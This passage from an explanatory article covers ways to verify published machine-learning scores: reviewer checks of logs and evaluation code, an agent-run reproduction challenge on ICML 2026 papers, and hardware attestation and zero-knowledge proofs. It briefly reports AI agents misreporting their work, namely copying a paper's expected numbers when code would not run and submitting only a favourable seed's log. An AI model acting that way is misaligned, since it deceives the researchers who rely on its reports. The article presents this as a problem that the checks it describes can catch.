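Outsiders can't rerun the evaluations behind many published scores. Hicsonmez and colleagues examined papers from five leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences and found that only 40% to 50% came with code, depending on the conference. The share fell at all five in 2025. The researchers propose two checks that reviewers could do without the full code.

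In one type of check, authors submit the logs of their main experiments, including the learning curves, and reviewers compare them with the paper. In another, authors submit the model's predictions and the evaluation code, usually as a notebook that runs in a browser. A reviewer reads the code, runs it and compares the result with the paper. The conference then publishes a rating, such as "consistent", "inconclusive" or "unavailable", next to the paper.

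Either check would catch the error in the classifier report. A reviewer who averaged the accuracies in the five logs would get 82.6. If the agent submitted only the fifth log, the reviewer could ask for the other four, since the report mentions five seeds.

Reviewing evaluation code seems manageable. In a very small trial, five experienced reviewers needed about five minutes on average for a short evaluation script and 45 minutes to an hour for a longer one. Even the longer time is well below the eight hours one journal needed to rerun an article's computations.

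Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that authors could forge the result files and that logs don't fully rule out leaked test data. They would also exempt some papers, including theoretical ones and those with private data, if the authors give a reason. Their proposal is therefore mainly useful against careless errors, which make up most of the known faults in agents' papers.

### Agents that reproduce a conference's papers

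Agents can do some of this work. From 15 July to 2 August 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, and alphaXiv, a site for discussing papers, ran a public challenge to reproduce papers from ICML, a major machine-learning conference. Hugging Face's official guide, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, tells agents to keep a logbook with a page for each major claim. The logging software saves the exact command, scripts, output and running time. The agent must also publish its working folder, without passwords or other secrets.

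An automated judge read the logbooks. Under Hugging Face's rules, a full reproduction or full falsification of a claim earned two points, a small-scale reproduction earned one, and anything else earned nothing. If the language model in an experiment wasn't the paper's own contribution, participants could replace it with a similar open model and still get full points.

Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers:

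| Result | Share of the papers examined |
|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | 51% |
| All claims reproduced (266 papers) | 12% |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | 23% |
| Conflicting results from different teams (242 papers) | 11% |

These figures don't measure how many ICML papers are reproducible. The papers had about 16 extracted claims each, so one verified claim is weak evidence that a paper is reproducible. Many of the other attempts were inconclusive because files were missing or the test was too small. The scoring also gave participants a reason to report a definite verdict even when they were unsure, and reviewers later disproved some of the claimed falsifications.

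The agents also read the paper before they ran anything. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, agents that had the paper sometimes copied the expected number when the code couldn't run. Someone who reads the saved commands and outputs can detect such copying more easily.

The challenge found real errors, including a flawed theorem, a loss function that differed between the paper and the code, and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens. Several authors confirmed the findings and began making corrections.

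Some logbooks state the limits of their evidence. One logbook page, *Provenance and evidence boundary*, identifies the exact version of the authors' code and states that the participant ran only two small test modules and a numerical check, without training a model. It also states that this is not an independent replication. An automated count of logbooks would miss the difference between such a limited check and a replication unless the judge read the page carefully.

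### Proving that a program produced a score

A developer that can't share its model could try to prove that a particular program produced the score. Hicsonmez and colleagues consider a secure third-party server to which authors would upload their code, model and data. The server would run the program and write a report, and a language model would search the code for hard-coded outputs. The researchers don't expect this soon because the server would be expensive to host, secure and maintain.

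Hardware attestation could reduce how much readers have to trust the server that runs an evaluation. Some processors have a protected area where even the computer's owner can't change a running program. The processor computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key from the manufacturer. If the program outputs the score with hashes of the model and test set, and the processor signs that output too, a reader can check that this program, model and test set produced the score. The reader still has to trust the manufacturer, and the whole evaluation has to run on suitable hardware.

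A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for this trust by letting a developer prove, without revealing the model, that a program with a known hash gave a certain output. But producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model. A proof would be prohibitively expensive for a test like ARC-AGI-3, where a single evaluation of Astra cost at least $17,000.

Both methods certify only that the computation took place. A script that just prints 84.2 would receive a valid certificate, so someone trustworthy still has to read the program. The classifier's fifth run could receive one too, because it scored 84.2. The certified program would expose the error only if it ran all five seeds and averaged them. The developer could also run the certified program many times and publish only the best certificate, unless a public register lists every run.

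### How much should be public?

Publishing everything makes a score easy to check, but it can ruin the benchmark because models may then be trained on the answers. Models learned some of SWE-bench's public tasks and solutions this way. Publishing full logs carries the same risk, since they contain the tasks and often the correct answers. Logs may also contain private data or product details that the developer wants to protect.

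Keeping a benchmark secret also prevents outsiders from correcting its answer key. Hu and colleagues could find SciCode's defects only because they had access to its problems and tests. If a hidden benchmark has similar defects, its owner has to find them or give outside specialists access.

Much of the information in the first table is safe to publish. The model version, harness, sampling settings, number of attempts, and a list of passes and failures under coded task names reveal nothing about the tasks. That list is enough to calculate the error bar for the difference between two models. Auditors can read the full logs under a confidentiality agreement.

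The owner can also publish a hash of the hidden tasks and answers before testing begins, then release the files when the benchmark is no longer useful. Readers can then confirm that nobody changed the answer key without a record. The wait may be short. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro about five months after making it.
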